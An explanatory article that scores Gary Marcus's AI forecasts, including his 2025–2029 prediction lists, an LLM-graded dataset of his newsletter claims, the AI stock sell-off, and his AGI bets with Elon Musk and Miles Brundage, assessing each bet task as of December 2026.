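Marcus did less well with his medium-confidence forecasts. He wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but they kept rising. With low confidence, he suggested that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model that year, which he defined as one that the AI community judged to be a huge leap across the board. OpenAI released GPT-5, but its reception was poor enough that the forecast holds by his definition.

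### The lists for 2026 and 2029

Marcus forecast that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. With less than a month of 2026 left, the forecast for that year has held so far by his own demanding definition of AGI. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published in September, Marcus (2026) argued that machines still struggle with many things smart people can usually do, such as avoiding making things up.

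He also expected AI to become an issue in the US midterm elections for the first time, which looks right. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states. His forecast that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product" can't be settled without sales figures. His forecast that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would "escalate" is too vague to score, particularly as Marcus counts Claude Code as neurosymbolic.

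Marcus also predicted that 2025 would become known as the year of the "peak bubble", although valuations might rise before they fell. He contributed a scenario to a *Politico Magazine* feature on "black swan" events that might stun the world in 2026. In his scenario, the AI bubble bursts and the public turns against the technology, according to Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026*.

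Marcus also predicted that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than those for 2025. He reasoned that researchers had become more open to new ideas, which made real progress more likely and the field harder to predict.

Marcus made nine forecasts for 2029, and Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gives odds on each. The market is tiny and uses play money, so the odds are only a rough guide to opinion.

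| Marcus's forecast for 2029 | Manifold's odds |
|---|---|
| China and the US will be roughly tied in LLMs | 22% |
| Pure LLMs will still hallucinate | 67% |
| Pure LLMs will still make stupid errors | 50% |
| Profit margins on LLMs will be slim | 50% |
| Human experts will still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs | 76% |
| Some occupations of 2025 will no longer exist | 90% |
| Driverless taxis will be common, but in under half of the world's major cities | 59% |
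| Specialized models will still beat general chatbots in many fields | 87% |
| Humanoid home robots over five feet tall will still be demos | 32% |

None of these questions can be settled yet. The two about "pure" LLMs may never be settled, because the leading chatbots already run code and search the web, and by 2029 there may be no pure LLM worth testing. The person who set up the market found Marcus's scoring of his own 2024 list debatable. They plan to settle these questions by general consensus and not to bet on them.

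### A dataset of 2,218 claims

The largest attempt to score Marcus uses his newsletter instead of his lists. Dave Goldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts going back to May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT graded them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked against evidence, and that he did best on specific, technical claims.

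The results vary by subject. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by the site frontpage (2026), Goldblatt said that the models had graded 57% of 120 claims about hallucination as supported and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. The rest of each group includes undecided claims, so it can't all be counted against Marcus on hallucination or for him on the bubble. Goldblatt thought the evidence was strongest against Marcus's claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, which Marcus had made more and more often as contrary evidence accumulated.

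The grades are hard to check. Claude judged every claim but didn't record its reasons or sources. ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documentation, which probably understates the companies' weaknesses. The two models agreed on the clearest groups of claims and differed on marginal ones. Goldblatt accepted that without sources the dataset is closer to "a structured first draft" than a final verdict, and had no good answer to the objection that LLMs were grading claims about LLMs.

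Even with perfect grading, the dataset would not be a forecasting record, because many of its claims are descriptions or opinions. The claims graded as supported include that Google's chatbot LaMDA isn't sentient and that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. The dataset also counts repeated claims, so Marcus can collect dozens of correct ones by writing in dozens of posts that models hallucinate. One commenter wanted to see how the claims fit together, because Marcus may be using a true claim about an error to support a doubtful one about the whole industry.

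### Profits and the bubble

The grades on the bubble claims also predate the sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026. Marcus had warned since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial "dud". He argued that companies were training similar models on similar data, so OpenAI would lose its lead, price wars would break out and profits would be hard to make. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) notes that prices have since fallen and competition has grown.

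Anthropic's accounts fit Marcus's forecast about profits better than they fit the word "dud". *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the second quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes. Marcus discounts the profitable quarter, saying Musk had heavily subsidized Anthropic.

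On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, and Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped". Eight days later he wrote that shares had fallen over six months by 29% at Nvidia, 35% at Oracle and 54% at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. In *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) added that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since September 2025, when he had called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble".

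Marcus was right about Oracle but early about the market as a whole. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the Nasdaq had set a record as late as October 2026. Marcus blamed the sell-off mainly on the AI companies' lack of profits, but also on the midterm results and a sudden change of chief executive at Nvidia, which he had not foreseen. Demand for chips was still strong in the summer. *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) mentions record quarterly revenue of over $96 billion at Nvidia in August.

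Marcus admitted in November that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He wrote that he had always thought the timing depended on investors' psychology, and that he could not say when they would change their minds.

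## The bet offered to Elon Musk and the bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's bets have clearer terms than his yearly lists, because two people who bet on a forecast have to agree on how to settle it. The first dates from late May 2022, when Elon Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. A day later, Marcus published his open letter and offered to bet Musk $100,000 that it wouldn't.

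Marcus named five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and formalize published mathematical proofs. He would lose if AI could do at least three of them that year. He argued that one or two successes wouldn't show that AI had become general. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three. He called this a clarification, and it follows from his reasoning, but it makes the bet harder for the other side to win.

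Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology companies, matched the stake, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet online, but Musk didn't reply. Some people who wanted to build AGI also thought the terms were reasonable. Ben Goertzel, who had worked on it for decades, tweeted that passing the tests would be real progress, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI.

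Everyone who added money to the bet backed Marcus. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) pointed out that forecasters on the site Metaculus thought Musk's side would probably win. Anyone with a spare $500,000 could therefore expect to make money by taking Musk's place, but apparently nobody did.

Marcus has since made Musk two larger offers, each of $1 million. The first came in April 2024, in response to Musk's mistaken forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus told Musk that the investor Damion Hankejh had offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus made the second offer in response to Musk's prediction on 31 August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In September, Marcus wrote that Musk had ignored both offers.

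### The terms of the Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years there. He wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two lists Marcus had proposed earlier, but left out physical ones such as cooking, partly because advances in hardware are hard to predict.

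The table lists the tasks in both bets. No panel has ruled on any of them, so the last column is a judgement based on the evidence discussed below.

| Task | Bet | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an unseen mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Both | Arguable |
| Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Both | Arguable, close to met |
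| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request, without gluing libraries together | Both | Arguable |
| Formalize proofs from the mathematical literature | Both | Arguable, close to met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations | Brundage | Arguable |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Brundage | Arguable |
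| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Brundage | Arguable |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Brundage | Unmet |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Brundage | Unmet |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Brundage | Arguable |
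| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Musk | Unmet |

Marcus and Brundage agreed to choose a panel of judges together and give it broad discretion. The judges must decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if no company has built a product for it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

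If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Where p is his chance of winning, Brundage breaks even when

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20/22, or about 91%. An update to the announcement attributes these odds to Brundage's strong confidence and warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

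Both men also pledged to donate their sums whatever the result, so the bet decides only who chooses the charities. This makes losing much less painful, so the 91% is a poor estimate of Brundage's confidence. It is his break-even point only if he sees no value in a donation to Marcus's charity.

The threshold of eight matters more than the odds. Three of the ten tasks require a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. Brundage needs at least one of these three even if AI can do the other seven, and one more for each of the seven it fails. If AI had an independent 95% chance of doing each of the seven, its chance of doing them all would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Even with a Nobel-caliber discovery guaranteed, Brundage's chance of winning would then be well short of 91% unless AI could also write the book or the screenplay. Progress on the tasks is probably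 linked, which would raise the 70% somewhat.

Scott Alexander thought Brundage had given Marcus terms that were too favorable. In a January 2025 post preserved on *Miles Brundage*, an index page for the Astral Codex Ten archive, he wrote that Marcus's public statements all sound as if modern AI is mostly hype, whereas the bet is about Nobel-caliber discoveries and Pulitzer-caliber books. Alexander didn't blame Marcus for taking the best terms he could find. But he worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 and fall just short of writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists even though most people would consider such progress extraordinarily fast.

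His example doesn't quite work, because an AI that made the discovery and managed the seven other tasks would reach eight without writing the book. But the broader objection is sound. Marcus can win while being wrong about most of what AI can do, and a win would be weak evidence that LLMs had hit a wall. Marcus and Brundage describe eight successes as strong evidence of generality, but seven would not necessarily be evidence against it. One reader of the announcement thought the three elite tasks went beyond AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

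### The four tasks in both bets

A fair test of the novel-reading task needs a book that the model has not seen, since a model could answer questions about *Macbeth* from study guides. The creator of the Manifold market *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* plans to put the whole text of a novel published after the model's training into the prompt and ask questions about the book.

One doubter in the comments there, who expected progress to plateau, had tried ChatGPT on a very short story. Patients behind a fence chant "10", a man looks through a hole, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11". ChatGPT, then running an old model, missed the point and suggested the number had no special meaning. In 2025 another user posted an answer from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which explained that the patients were counting their victims, though the joke is old and R1 may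 have seen it explained.

Reading a whole novel is harder mainly because a model has more to keep track of. Ordinary readers forget minor characters too, so a model doesn't need perfect recall to match them. The remaining doubt is about reliability, since even the best model on Humanity's First Exam sometimes answered easy questions inconsistently.

Films add pictures, sound and timing, so a model could get much of the plot from the dialogue alone and still miss a joke that depends on an actor's expression. The Brundage version is also stricter than the Musk one because it requires the model to write a summary without giving away the ending or making anything up. In December 2024, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* gave both the novel task and the film task a 99% chance of being accomplished before 2030.

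The difficulty with the code prediction is the phrase "reliably construct bug-free". Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* softened the wording because its creator considered "bug-free" silly and untestable. Taken literally, the phrase is extremely demanding. If a model averaged one bug per 10,000 lines, scattered at random, only about 37% of its 10,000-line programs would have none. To get to 95%, it would have to average one bug in roughly 195,000 lines, which few human programmers could do.

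Coding agents can produce long programs that work, and a non-expert can now get a usable prototype from a short request. Judges who read "bug-free" as "no bugs that a competent user would notice" might well pass such programs. Traders on Manifold gave the softened version 80% in July 2025. By September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the original task 95%, according to the list of related questions beside LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write* (2023).

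Marcus and Brundage have made the formalization task easier. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, presumably because an "arbitrary" proof can rest on decades of earlier work that nobody has formalized. After Litt discussed the task with Ernest Davis, who had framed the original challenge, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or within a fixed number of pages of them. They have not yet announced that number. An AI must formalize 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics, all correctly.

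Requiring a perfect score makes this task harder than it looks. A system that succeeded on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and it would need about 97% for an even chance. Still, this is one of the tasks on which AI progressed most in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of its author's forecasts, reported in August that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs that formal checkers had verified. Those agents could choose arguments that suited the existing libraries, whereas the bet requires the AI to follow somebody else's proof and fill in any steps the author left out as obvious.

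The amendment applies only to Brundage. Musk's version still refers to arbitrary proofs.

### Biographies, games and legal briefs

An amendment to the biography task requires the biographies to match New York Times obituaries in length and quality. Getting the facts right may be easier, since a system can search for sources and check each statement against them, and the bet rules out only "obvious" hallucinations. Style is a bigger obstacle. Planned Obsolescence, whose author is otherwise impressed by recent progress, describes AI agents' writing as still poor.

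Legal briefs are similar. A system can easily check a database to see whether a cited case exists, so a carefully built one should be able to avoid inventing any. It would also have to avoid misdescribing real cases, because a brief that did so would hardly be cogent. Recent models rarely make up references to academic papers, which is encouraging for Brundage but doesn't test their legal work.

AI models have improved quickly at games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The higher score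 is relevant because the bet permits some tailoring.

Commercial games are longer and messier. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play, and that Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Both games are decades old, and the models could have learned from the many guides to them. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test because it is new. Agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Six wins in ten might be enough to show "the basics", which is all the bet requires, but a model must manage that in almost any game and within hours.

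### The three elite tasks

The book task may be hard to judge, as a dispute over a French novel shows. *Ghostwriting or Genius?* (Cordingley, 2026) recounts how the Goncourt Academy dropped Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir* from the running for France's most prestigious literary prize after an anonymous account, using the AI detector Pangram, claimed that AI had written almost all of it. Orélien denies using AI. The book had sold about 35,000 copies and won another prize.

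If the accusation were true, AI prose would have impressed critics and prize juries. That still wouldn't settle the task, which allows little or no human involvement and also requires non-fiction, and a detector can't show who devised the plot or chose among drafts. The other evidence points against AI. Planned Obsolescence used a lower standard, an original text adventure as good as an admired one or a visual novel better than one, and the two AI models that helped with the scoring both rated it as unmet by any system. Screenplays are shorter than books, but nothing comparable to the mathematical results suggests that AI is close to writing an Oscar-caliber one.

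The Nobel-caliber task is much less settled. Besides the open questions already mentioned, several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof.

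There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would first have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery. The Navier–Stokes result is surely important enough. The "paradigm-shifting" condition is harder to meet, because a proof can answer an old question without changing how people in the field think. The judges would probably want to see whether the methods led to new work, which takes longer than a few months.

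They would also have to assess the human contribution. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied a crucial idea, and it would be hard to claim "little or no human involvement". In a passage from IEEE Spectrum quoted by Willison (2026), Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, envisages collaborations with "humans claiming the creative parts" and AI doing most of the technical work. Such collaborations would transform mathematics but would not meet the terms of the bet.

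A lenient panel could reasonably pass this task on the mathematics alone. Brundage would then need all seven of the more ordinary tasks, so a single invented court case or failed formalization might matter more to the outcome than the Millennium Prize.

### Musk's cooking task

Cooking remains out of reach by the standard forecasters use. The rules of Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, copied from a Metaculus question, require a robot to prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes in at least three kitchens it has not seen before, with a failure rate of at most 1%. One spoiled dish in twenty would be a 5% failure rate, so a robot could spoil a dish and still pass only if it cooked at least 100. The Metaculus question, written by Barnett, had a community forecast of 27% in October 2024, and the Manifold copy stood at 24% in September 2025. In 2026, Marcus asked the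 roboticist Rodney Brooks about humanoid robots, and Brooks said that none in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

Musk's side could win without that task, since three of the other four would be enough. In January 2025 Metaculus forecast a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of the five before 2030. Metaculus listed the tasks in 2022, before Marcus specified that a single system had to do them. Today's general-purpose models make that condition less of an obstacle than it once seemed, so Musk may have passed up a bet he would have won.

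### The outlook for the end of 2027

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". This is defensible if "solved" means that someone has demonstrated dependable performance under the bet's conditions. Half of the tasks include the word "reliably" or a ban on making things up, and models still make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. But the judges have to decide what would be feasible with up to $1 million and ten person-weeks per task, and by that standard zero is probably too low. A determined team looks able to complete, or nearly complete, at least the tasks involving novels and formalization.

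Marcus has not softened his position since. In December 2026, the Turkish news report *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, from Anadolu Ajansı, said he had told a conference in Dubai that AGI will not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. If Musk's latest forecast is right, however, Brundage will win easily, because all ten tasks in the Brundage bet are digital and the forecast has the same deadline as the bet.

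In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The mathematical results of 2026 have since improved Brundage's chances on one of the tasks that had looked hardest. Marcus still has the easier side, because he wins if AI fails any three of the ten tasks, and it looks likely to fail the book and screenplay tasks.
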